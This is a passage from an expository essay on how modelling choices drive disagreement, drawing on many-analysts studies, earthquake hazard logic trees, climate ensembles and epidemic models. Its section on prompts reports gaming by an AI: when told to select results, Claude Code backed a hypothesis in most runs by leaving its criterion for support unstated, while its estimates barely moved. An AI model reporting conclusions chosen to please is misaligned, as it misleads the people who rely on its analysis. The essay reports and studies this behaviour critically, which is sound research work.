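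The last column is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For volume, 90 agents counted dollars and 60 counted shares, and the two groups were 10.7 points apart, so the variance between them is about 0.6 × 0.4 × 10.7², or 27. Variance, unlike the interquartile range, is sensitive to extreme values. For volatility, the choice between logarithm and level explains only 21 percent of the variance, even though agents that made the same choice mostly agreed to within 0.12 points. A few outlying estimates probably account for the low percentage. For market efficiency and the realized spread, agents that made the same choice still differed a lot, so no single decision determines the result.

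A choice as small as whether to take an absolute value could reverse the sign of the estimated trend in market efficiency. Some agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next and is zero in a perfectly efficient market. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, its signed value rises but its absolute value falls. The median trend was +1.6 percent a year among agents that took absolute values and −0.6 percent among those that kept the sign.

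### Agreement that comes from habit or imitation

The agents used fewer methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, whereas 58 percent of the human teams had worked with relative changes from one period to the next, though the agents' instructions may have favoured a trend line. The two models also tended to choose different methods. For market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose a variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short intervals.

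Gao and Xiao then gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models. These agents' median estimates for the quoted spread and volatility nearly matched those of the Claude agents. For volume, 34 of the 35 counted shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. This near-agreement came from a shared habit of counting shares, but someone who had used only these agents might have mistaken it for certainty.

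Peer review did little to narrow the spread of estimates. Two AI reviewers criticized each report, and the agents then revised their work. In revising, 42 percent of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11 percent for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28 percent of the estimates moved toward the median and 36 percent moved away from it. Feedback did narrow the spread in the human study, though Gao and Xiao tested only one round of review with simple prompts.

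In the last stage, the agents read the five highest-rated reports. Within the measures on which they converged, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent, apparently because they copied. Of the agents that had used autocorrelation, 71 percent switched to the variance ratio used in the top reports. For volume, 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. With 90 agents counting dollars and 60 counting shares at the start, those rates would leave about 53 counting dollars and 97 counting shares, so the group would still be divided even though most agents had switched.

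### Listing the choices instead

Running 150 agents mostly produces the same few analyses. Gao and Xiao therefore built a second system with four agents. One lists the defensible choices for analyzing a published paper, another rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

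The system reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers and ran 1,755 alternative analyses. In one paper, all 216 alternatives had the same sign as the published result, but the typical effect was about half as large. In another, 78 percent of the alternatives had the opposite sign. In papers where at least one alternative supported the published conclusion, the most important choice changed the share of supporting alternatives by 15 to 93 percentage points. The papers often did not discuss the choices that mattered most.

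Agreement among many analyses can mislead when they share a flaw. In one paper, 91 of 192 alternative analyses kept the published result's sign and significance, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. Their agreement therefore added little support for that result.

The list also depends on who writes it. When an OpenAI model repeated the procedure, it reached the same overall verdict as the original run on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, it never proposed a correction for trends that had already differed between the groups, and 46 percent of its analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10 percent in the original run.

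### The effect of the model and the prompt

Analysts sometimes disagree because they answer different questions, as with dollars and shares, but fixing the question removes only some of the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told every AI agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran four language models nearly 5,000 times on three data sets: the red cards, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and surveys of American voters. On the voter surveys, even runs that passed a check for valid methods disagreed about the sign of the effect.

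They also varied the prompt. The most skeptical version called the hypothesis implausible, and the most favorable encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two prompts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect by comparison. Excluding runs that an AI auditor rejected narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor rejected about a third of all runs, and more than half of those from the two prompts that asked for support.

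Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026) that a prompt can change the conclusion with little change in the estimates. They gave the immigration task to Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration weakens support for social policy had no clear effect on the average estimate. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 5, up from 3. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19 to 26 percent, which could be chance.

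Claude Code seems to have done this mostly by not saying in advance what would count as support. Under the instruction to select, 12 of its 20 plans contained no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. A rule fixed beforehand would have left less room for this. Similarly, fixing the specification in a safety case beforehand leaves less room to choose one after seeing what the model can satisfy.

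Researchers dispute whether human analysts' beliefs affect their results in a similar way. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reported that teams' views on immigration influenced their estimates in the 2022 study. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) traced the association to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 results from four teams. When they corrected the error, the association was no longer statistically significant.

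### When recorded choices explain little

In the immigration study, Breznau and colleagues identified 166 modelling decisions and team characteristics, and tried to explain the results using the 107 that at least three teams shared. The design of the analyses explained 2.6 percent of the variance in the estimates, the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2 percent, and about 95 percent remained unexplained. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the results for trading volume, that a reviewer could find most of the judgment in an analysis by checking one or two decisions.

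Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test for their agents, using 15 decisions that had been influential in the human study:

| Share explained by the 15 decisions | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variance in the estimates | 4% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Variance within a team or run | 2% | 22% | 1% |
| Differences in the final conclusion | 12% | 26% | 60% |

The two agents had the same task and data, so the share of the variation in results that a few decisions explain depends on the analyst as well as the question. The agents' shares are approximate because software extracted their decisions from the code by pattern matching, and any extraction errors would tend to lower the shares.

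Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, interprets the human results more mildly. The teams could combine six measures of policy support with several measures of immigration, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Much of the variation was also within teams, and most estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023) replied in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

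Engzell's last point is probably the strongest. If the true effect is near zero, much of the variance may be noise that no decision would explain. The first point is weaker because the recorded decisions included the choice of outcome and the choice of immigration measure. If those choices had caused most of the spread, they should have explained more of it.

Modelling choices could still have mattered despite the low percentages, because the statistical test mostly detects decisions that shift the estimate in a consistent direction. For example, if adding a control variable raises the estimate by 2 in a sample of rich countries and lowers it by 2 in a broader sample, its average effect is zero even though it changes every result. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models by varying the decisions themselves, and in those models 23 decisions explained only 16 percent of the variance.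 Since nothing else varied in the simulation, most of the remaining variance presumably came from how the decisions combined. Breznau and colleagues looked for such combinations among the 71 real teams and found none that explained much more, but with so few teams they could include only a few combinations at a time.

The claim that most of the judgment in a model lies in a few structural choices therefore holds for some questions but has failed a serious test on another. It seems to hold best when a word in the question, such as "volume", has two meanings with very different trends. This makes it hard for someone auditing a world model to know beforehand whether approving the two or three most conspicuous assumptions will be enough.

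### Measures and mechanisms

Choosing a statistical measure is only partly like choosing a mechanism. Dollar volume and share volume both correctly describe the same market, so no further data could show that either is false. By contrast, the logistic and Monod models of the algae make incompatible claims about why growth stops, and doubling the nutrient would test those claims. In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, choosing what "volume" means is more like writing the safety specification than building the world model.

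Some choices in these studies are closer to structural ones. Fitting a straight line to the quoted spread assumes that it falls by the same amount every year, while fitting one to its logarithm assumes that it falls by the same percentage. Within the ten years of data, the two give similar rates, around 6 percent a year. If extrapolated, the first fit reaches zero around 2036, while the second never does. But nobody asked the agents to extrapolate, and unlike in Unsatz, there was no hidden equation to check their answers against. The many-analysts studies are good evidence that competent analysts make different choices, but weaker evidence about how often they would get a mechanism wrong.

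### Earthquake models for nuclear sites

Engineers who assess a nuclear site need to know how often the ground will shake harder than a given level, even when experts disagree about the mechanisms. The answer depends on which faults are active, how large their earthquakes can be and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance, and seismologists have rival models for each.

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each used panels of experts to estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Together, the two projects were something like an unplanned many-analysts study. Their median estimates were fairly close, but their means were far apart at many sites, partly because one expert's model of ground shaking strongly affected the Livermore mean. Government and industry then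 set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

The procedure named after the committee has four levels of effort, and nuclear sites usually call for one of the upper two. At Level 3, a team of evaluators reviews the data and holds workshops where specialists argue for their own models and others challenge them. The team then weights the models and must document its reasons, while a panel of reviewers follows the work from the start. The aim is to represent the centre and the full range of technically defensible views, so the experts do not have to reach a consensus. Not requiring consensus seems sensible, given how easily Gao and Xiao's agents converged by imitation.

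A logic tree records the result. Each uncertain question is a fork, each possible answer is a branch with a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to one. Suppose experts give a weight of 0.3 to a nearby fault being active and 0.7 to its being inactive. They also give 0.4 to a model in which shaking weakens slowly with distance and 0.6 to one in which it weakens quickly. With invented hazard figures, the tree has four paths:

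| Fault | Shaking weakens | Weight | Strong shakings per million years | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | slowly | 0.12 | 400 | 48.0 |
| Active | quickly | 0.18 | 100 | 18.0 |
| Inactive | slowly | 0.28 | 30 | 8.4 |
| Inactive | quickly | 0.42 | 5 | 2.1 |

The mean rate is 76.5 per million years, or about one in 13,000 years. The median is only 30 per million years, because the two lowest rates together have 70 percent of the weight. The first path has only 12 percent of the weight but contributes 63 percent of the mean. This is how one expert's model could make the means of two studies differ widely while their medians stayed close.

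Whether this site is accepted can depend on the weight a group of experts gives the active fault. If a regulator accepted at most 100 strong shakings per million years, the site would pass with a weight of 0.3 but fail with a weight of 0.5, which would give a mean of 117.5. A weight of 0.1 would give a mean of 35.5.

The tree also shows why recorded choices can leave variance unexplained. Whether the fault is active accounts for 57 percent of the variance between the paths, and the model of shaking accounts for 18 percent. The remaining quarter comes from the interaction between the two choices, since the model of shaking matters much more when the fault is active. An analysis that treated the choices separately would leave that quarter unexplained, even though the paths differ only in these two choices.

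### Where the weights come from and how to test them

The calculation has the same form as Bayesian model averaging, but the weights come largely from judgment. Seismologists disagree about how to interpret the weights. Some treat a weight as the probability that a model is right, which makes sense only if exactly one model at each fork is right. Others treat it as a rating of the model's merit, which makes it less clear what the weighted mean represents.

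Stacking would instead set the weights from data, but there are few observations of the rare shaking that matters. US rules for new reactors use ground motions with annual probabilities of around one in 10,000 and lower. With 50 years of records at each of 100 sites, the expected number of observations of such shaking would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be 61 percent. If the true rate were three times as high, the chance of seeing none would still be 22 percent. In practice the records are less informative than this, because one earthquake can shake several sites.

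Balanced rocks provide a longer record. Suppose a rock at the site has stood for 10,000 years and would have toppled in the strong shaking of the example. Its chance of surviving that long is about 2 percent on the path with 400 shakings per million years and 95 percent on the path with 5. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule reduces the first path's weight from 12 percent to 0.3 percent and the mean from 76.5 to about 23 shakings per million years. A team led by Anna Rood tested rocks this way in 2020 near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. For shaking expected about once in 10,000 years, the test lowered the mean estimate by roughly a quarter and narrowed the range by about half.

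Rocks that are still standing provide evidence about weights that would otherwise be opinion. They can show that an estimate of shaking is too high, but evidence that an estimate is too low is rarer, because where strong shaking has toppled the rocks, there is usually nothing left to date. The experts' procedure has been tested less. Testing it would require two separate groups to carry out full SSHAC studies of the same site without contact, which is unlikely given the cost and the small number of specialists.

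Analysts cannot use evidence from rocks or workshops to weight a branch that nobody has included in the logic tree. Before March 2011, Japan's official assessment of the plate boundary off its northeast coast did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake. The experts had divided the boundary into segments and expected smaller earthquakes on them. When several segments broke together, the resulting tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The SSHAC workshops do give outside specialists a chance to propose a missing branch.

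## Climate models with varied parameters and with varied structures

A logic tree can include both uncertain parameter values and competing mechanisms, but climate scientists mostly study the two separately for practical reasons. A research group can run its own model hundreds of times with different parameter values, whereas testing a different structure usually requires a model that another group has spent years building.

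Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and water move between them. In the UK Earth System Model (UKESM), a box at the equator measures about 208 by 139 kilometres. Clouds are far smaller than that, so the model relies on parameterizations, which are formulas for processes too small or too complex to simulate. One might estimate cloud cover from the average humidity and temperature of the box. The choice of formulas is part of the model's structure, and the adjustable numbers in the formulas, such as the speed at which ice falls out of a cloud, are its parameters.

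A perturbed-parameter ensemble consists of many runs of one model with different parameter values. A multi-model ensemble consists of runs of models from different research groups. The best-known multi-model ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose fifth and sixth rounds supplied projections for the 2013 and 2021 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

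### How wide the two kinds of ensemble are

The usual yardstick is climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in global average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2004, James Murphy and colleagues at the UK's Met Office estimated it by varying 29 parameters of one of their models. In 2011, Benjamin Sanderson published results from a much larger ensemble of the same model, which volunteers had run on home computers, and from an ensemble of an American model, CAM. The first row below is a 5-to-95 percent range, and the others run from the lowest result to the highest:

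| Ensemble | What varies | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Met Office model, 2004 | parameters | 2.4 to 5.4 |
| Met Office model, home computers | parameters | 1.7 to 9.9 |
| CAM | parameters | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| CMIP5 | structure | 2.1 to 4.7 |
| CMIP6 | structure | 1.8 to 5.6 |

*Detection of potential structural deficiencies in a global aerosol model* (Prévost, Regayre and colleagues, 2026) points out that varying the parameters of one model can produce a range of results as wide as the range across dozens of models, or wider. In the table, this holds for the Met Office model but not for CAM, so the size of parametric uncertainty depends on the model's structure. A group that had only CAM could have varied its parameters and concluded that climate sensitivity was known to within one degree.

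The width of a perturbed-parameter ensemble depends on how far the researchers choose to vary each parameter, whereas in a multi-model ensemble, each group has tuned its model to match observations, so each structure appears at only one setting of its parameters. Other settings may match observations equally well. In *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models*, Peatier, Sanderson and Terray (2024) ran a French atmospheric model 102 times with 30 varied parameters and used the results to predict the errors of 100,000 more settings. From those predicted to match or beat the official version, they picked twelve with different patterns of error. Earlier studies had found that comparably good versions of one model can project very different future climates.

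### Observations that no setting can match together

Varying the parameters can also reveal a fault in the structure. A straight line fitted to the simple machine needed one slope at low effort and another at high effort. A climate model may likewise need one setting to match the measurements in one place and another setting to match them elsewhere. If no single setting matches the measurements in both places, something other than the varied parameters is probably wrong.

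Prévost and colleagues looked for such conflicts in how UKESM handles aerosols, the small airborne particles whose cooling effect is the most uncertain part of human influence on the climate. They used 221 runs of the model in which 37 parameters varied together, within ranges that experts had judged plausible. Because 221 runs cover a 37-dimensional space very sparsely, they trained fast approximations of the model on the runs, predicted its output for a million parameter settings, and compared the predictions with measurements across Europe in January 2017.

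The clearest conflict concerned sulfate. Over most of the settings, the model has too little of it in western Europe and too much in northern Europe. For each region, Prévost and colleagues kept the 5,000 settings that came closest to the measurements, and found none in common. They then relaxed the standard and kept more. The middle column gives the overlap one would expect by chance if the two selections had nothing to do with each other:

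| Settings kept for each region | Overlap expected by chance | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 625 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 235,000 | 55,225 | 422 |

Even the 422 shared settings fit the measurements poorly. They typically give about 27 percent too little sulfate in the west and 21 percent too much in the north, and they worsen the fit to most of the other measured quantities.

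Two parameters cause more than three quarters of the parametric uncertainty in sulfate. One is the acidity of cloud droplets, which controls how fast sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate, and the other is the speed at which particles settle on the ground. The model uses a single worldwide value for each, so a change that adds sulfate in the west also adds it in the north.

The conflict between the western and northern measurements distorts what researchers learn about the parameters. The western measurements favour low acidity and slow settling, while the northern ones favour higher acidity and a middling settling speed. The 422 compromise settings fall into two groups that neither region favours on its own, one with low acidity and fairly fast settling and the other with high acidity and slow settling.

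Measurements in central and northern Europe each favour low European emissions of sulfur dioxide, and those in western Europe hardly restrict them. But when Prévost and colleagues kept only the model settings that roughly agreed with measurements in all three regions, those settings combined extremely high emissions with extremely fast removal from the air. This combination mostly compensates for a fault elsewhere in the model, so someone who saw only the final range of emissions might mistake it for a finding about emissions.

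More data do not solve this. Prévost and colleagues describe earlier work in which more than 9,000 aerosol measurements reduced the uncertainty about aerosols' effect through clouds by only 6 percent, partly because fitting different measurements meant moving the parameters in opposite directions. In another attempt, researchers could use just 13 of 450 measurements before conflicts between them began to weaken the result.

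### From a conflict to its cause

Software can find these conflicts, but explaining them takes knowledge of the subject. Prévost and colleagues expect that letting cloud acidity vary from place to place, an obvious repair for the sulfate problem, would make it worse, because clouds would become less acidic in the clean north, where the model already makes too much sulfate. They suspect the model's simplified chemistry. Hydrogen peroxide turns much of the sulfur dioxide into sulfate in winter, and the model limits it to prescribed levels that do not respond to regional conditions. They acknowledge that this explanation relies on expert judgment, and they have not yet tested a repair based on it.

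A conflict between the model and measurements can also arise without a structural fault. The measurements may be less accurate than assumed, the fast approximation may be off, or the researchers may have left an important parameter fixed. Near Mount Etna, for instance, every run produced more haze than instruments recorded, probably because the model used average volcanic emissions from the 1970s to 1997, while the volcano was unusually quiet in January 2017. Correcting this requires new input data but no new equation.

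An older study shows how easily one can blame the wrong component for a model's error. In *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model*, McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2016) ran FAMOUS, a fast, coarse climate model that simulates vegetation, 100 times with different values for seven land-surface parameters. They compared the simulated forest cover in four regions with observations. At the standard setting, the model produced far too little forest in the Amazon but roughly the right amount in the other regions. Settings that corrected the Amazon's forest cover produced far too much forest in the other regions.

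McNeall and colleagues at first made no allowance for structural error in the model, and the observations ruled out about 88 percent of the parameter space. Once they allowed for this error, the observations ruled out just under half. Much of the apparent knowledge about the parameters had therefore come from assuming that the model's structure was correct.

One possible cause was that the vegetation component lacked the deep roots of Amazonian trees. Four years later, McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator*, treated local temperature and rainfall as extra inputs and set them to realistic values for the Amazon. The forest cover was then tolerably accurate even at the standard setting. The simulated climate of the Amazon had been too hot and dry, and there was no need to assume a fault in the vegetation component as well.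 If developers had added deep roots to correct the forest cover, they might have introduced a second error that masked the error in the climate.

### Calibrating around the error

Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, automated the search for conflicts and made it part of calibration. Their September 2026 method leaves out the observations that the model seems unable to match:

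1. For each target, such as rainfall in one band of latitude, the program finds the two parameters that affect it most and trains a fast approximation on them.
2. It keeps the parameter values for which the prediction agrees with the observation to within about two standard deviations.
3. If targets that depend on the same two parameters leave no values in common, it drops the target involved in the most conflicts and checks again.
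4. It combines the remaining restrictions on all the parameters. If no setting survives, it tries again with about a hundred times as many candidates. If there is still none, it drops further targets.

The fourth step distinguishes a structural fault from bad luck in sampling. If the data restrict each of five parameters to 5 percent of its range, only about three settings in ten million are acceptable, so a search of one million settings could easily find none even if the model were right.

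Yang and colleagues applied the method to 100 runs of a recent version of CAM with 34 varied parameters. This narrowed the parameter ranges considerably and identified settings with smaller errors than the default on several measures. When they instead set the method to tolerate structural error, the parameters shifted toward values that compensated for that error.

This is useful for someone who has to work with the model as it is. But the dropped observations are the best evidence that the structure is wrong. If the logistic model of the algae were calibrated this way, mostly on data from ordinary cultures and a little from a culture with double the nutrient, the method might well discard the data from the second culture and return a precise carrying capacity. The program reports which observations it drops, so a user can examine them. Yang and colleagues also write that algorithms alone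 cannot resolve the trade-offs between targets. They had excluded two cloud variables beforehand because this family of models is known to simulate them badly.

### Why a multi-model ensemble is not a random sample

Varying one model's parameters can reveal a fault in the model but not what a better structure would predict. Comparing models built by different groups seems the natural way to find that out. If these models were a random sample of reasonable structures, their average would become more accurate as more models were added, and their spread would measure the uncertainty.

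*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that a multi-model ensemble usually contains whichever models their teams choose to enter, because there are no agreed criteria for leaving one out. The models are therefore not a random sample, and many are related. CMIP6 includes the British model HadGEM3 and UKESM, another British model built on it, along with Australian and Korean models that use a version of the same atmosphere model. Even groups that write their own code learn from the same literature and tune their models to many of the same observations.

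Shared errors do not average out. If the errors of n models have a standard deviation σ and each pair has a correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each model's error has standard deviation σ, the error in the mean of 30 independent models has a standard deviation of 0.18σ. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.72σ, about the same as for two independent models. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly reduce it, since it cannot fall below 0.71σ.

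Climate scientists have defended averaging models' predictions by arguing that the average matches past observations better than individual models typically do. Manski replies that this can follow from algebra alone. Suppose the true warming is 3 degrees and three models predict 4, 5 and 6. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, which average about 4.7, while the average prediction of 5 has a squared error of 4. The average prediction has the lower error even though all three models overestimate the warming. Its squared error can never exceed the average of the models' squared errors, so its better match with observations is not evidence that the models' errors cancel.

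### Weights, and the models that warmed too much

Many researchers give every model the same weight, a practice known as "model democracy". A common alternative rewards models for performance and independence:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²)]

Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. If three models fit equally well, but two are identical and the third is very different, the denominators are 2, 2 and 1. The identical models get 25 percent each and the third gets 50 percent. This method treats near-copies much as stacking does, although it uses the similarity of the models' output to measure how closely they are related. Researchers still have to choose a, b and which observations to use.

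Whether to weight all models equally became an urgent question with CMIP6, in which several models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. These included UKESM (about 5.3 °C) and HadGEM3 (about 5.5 °C), which have nearly the same atmosphere component, so equal weighting, or "model democracy", counted it twice. Some of the high-sensitivity models also simulated faster warming in recent decades than was observed. Peatier and colleagues note that an unadjusted average of the CMIP6 models could overestimate future warming.

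For its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated climate sensitivity by combining evidence from physical processes, the temperature record since the nineteenth century and ancient climates, rather than from the spread of the models. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. It then used this estimate and the observed warming to adjust the projections of global temperature. For many regional changes, it reported what models show at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, so that it could still use the rainfall patterns from models that reach that level too early.

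The adjustment matters most for high emissions. In 2020, Lukas Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 CMIP6 models by performance and independence. For the last two decades of this century, the unweighted average projection was 4.1 °C above the 1995 to 2014 level, and the weighted average was 3.7 °C. The IPCC's best estimate was about 3.5 °C. These corrections all lower the projected warming, which is reassuring, but they are partly based on the same evidence about recent warming.

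A model can also match recent climate well and still have a serious fault. CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5 °C, simulated the twentieth century well. When researchers used it to simulate the last ice age, it produced a world more than 11 °C colder than before industrialization, whereas geological evidence indicates roughly 6 °C. They traced much of the problem to the treatment of ice in clouds, including an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals. Correcting this treatment lowered the sensitivity to about 4 °C. Weighting models only by their fit to the twentieth century would have done little to penalize CESM2.

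In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) quotes the IPCC's conclusion that no universal, robust method for weighting models exists. He argues that researchers should stop combining the models into one forecast and instead ask which policy performs acceptably under all of them.

### Choosing a policy without weights

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, proposed using minimax regret to choose a climate policy. A policy's regret under a given model is how much worse its result is than that of the best policy for that model. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

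Suppose there are two models, one with mild damage from warming and one with severe damage. The invented costs below include both the damage and the expense of cutting emissions:

| Cuts in emissions | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Medium | 4 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast | 7 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

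Minimax regret selects the medium policy. Choosing by average cost requires a probability for the severe model. Slow cuts are best if that probability is below 20 percent, medium cuts if it is between 20 and 50 percent, and fast cuts if it is higher. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* contrasts minimax regret with the maximin rule, which considers only the worst outcome of each policy. Maximin would select fast cuts, since their highest cost, 9, is lower than that of the other policies.

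The rule needs no weights, but its choice depends heavily on which models are on the list, as with the worst-case safety proofs described earlier. If someone adds a catastrophic model, however implausible, in which the three policies cost 60, 30 and 15, their largest regrets become 45, 15 and 5, and the rule switches to fast cuts.

### One hundred structures for one decision

In July 2026, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied this rule to a much longer list in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They combined five scenarios for population, income and emissions, two simple climate models, two assumptions about when people can start removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, and five formulas for the economic damage from warming, which made 100 structures. For each structure, they averaged over the uncertain parameters and calculated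 the best path of emissions cuts. They then tested each path in all 100 structures.

The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A path that maximizes average welfare, with every structure weighted equally, reaches zero nearly thirty years later. Under the first path, peak warming averages 2.2 °C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6 °C depending on the structure. Over all 10,000 combinations of path and structure, peak warming ranges from 1.8 to 5 °C.

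The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more than the best amount for a model structure causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less than that amount, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high.

Most of this comes from the damage formulas and the socioeconomic scenarios. Four of the five damage formulas reduce income in the year of the warming, while the fifth reduces economic growth, so its losses accumulate. After 50 years, an economy that loses 1 percent of each year's income to warming is 1 percent smaller, while one whose annual growth falls from 2 to 1 percent is 39 percent smaller. The two effects may be hard to tell apart in a short record, just as a fixed ceiling could not be told apart from a nutrient running out in the original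 culture of algae.

When the growth formula is run over several centuries, it leaves the range of its data and projects gains from warming of up to thousands of times normal income for cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland. Rennels and colleagues therefore capped the gains at 500 percent. The cap is reasonable, but it is another structural choice, and it affects the formula that produces the highest regrets.

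Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. By their definitions, this path should also have the highest average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each structure does not depend on the path chosen. Yet their path with the highest average welfare reaches zero nearly thirty years later. They optimized that path freely but picked the other two from the list of 100, which may explain part of the gap. Perhaps many different paths also have almost the same average welfare. Either way, aversion to regret cannot explain the whole gap.

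The study also cannot show whether structure matters more than parameters, because it averages over the parameters before calculating regret. Its ranking of the structural choices is limited too, because a choice with two similar options will seem to matter less than one with five. The study uses five damage formulas but only two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, both from the same economic model. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that better alternatives were hard to find.

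### Projections that nobody can score yet

Past projections of global temperature have been fairly accurate. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. After adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on climate, they found that 14 were consistent with the warming that followed. This is good evidence that the models capture the main effect of greenhouse gases over a few decades.

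A good match with historical data provides much less evidence about the late twenty-first century, when warming may go well beyond anything in the instrumental record, or about regional details such as sulfate over Europe and forest in the Amazon. Manski points out that nobody has shown that such a match implies skill in predicting the future climate. Researchers therefore cannot yet tell which of equal weights, performance weights or the IPCC's adjustments gives the best projections for 2100. Even in 2100, they will have only one outcome to compare the projections with, under whichever path emissions took.

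## Epidemic models scored against what happened

Epidemic forecasters learn within weeks how accurate they were, while climate modellers may wait decades. Since 2020, dozens of groups with structurally different models have sent weekly forecasts to shared archives before anyone knew the outcomes. These archives are a good test of whether an ensemble accounts for structural uncertainty.

### Compartments and what they leave out

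The basic epidemic model divides a population of N people into three compartments, the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the daily rate of recovery. The ratio β/γ, called R₀, is the average number of people one case infects at the start of the epidemic. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, R₀ is 2 and infections at first double about every three and a half days. Infections peak at 15 percent of the population, and about 80 percent catch the disease before it dies out.

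A modeller can change this structure in several ways:

- Age groups: a table of contact rates within and between groups replaces the single β.
- Changing behaviour: β falls as infections rise. If people halve their contacts once 0.1 percent of the population is infected, growth stops near that level instead of at 15 percent.
- Waning immunity: recovered people become susceptible again. If immunity lasts a year on average, the disease never dies out, and in the long run about 0.7 percent of people are infected at any time.

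When only one person in 100,000 is infected, the basic model and the versions with changing behaviour and waning immunity give almost the same curve, so early case counts cannot show which model is right.

*The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status* includes behaviour and waning immunity in a model of COVID-19 in South Korea. Its sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time, by 25 percent in either direction where there are no reliable data. This identifies the parameters that most affect the model's results, but it does not test whether people adapt as the equations assume.

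### CovidSim's 940 parameters

CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates individual people who meet at home, at work, and in schools and universities. Its results helped persuade the British government to adopt a suppression policy in March 2020. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) examined how far the model's predictions depended on its parameters.

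They counted 940, many of which, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from CovidSim's developers, they tried varying 60 and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, which differed in R₀ and in the number of new intensive care cases per week that switched restrictions on and off:

| | Tighter control | Looser control |
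|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Cases that switch restrictions on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average variation in the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average variation in predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Variance due to the top three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

Variation here means the standard deviation divided by the mean. The three most influential parameters were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate.

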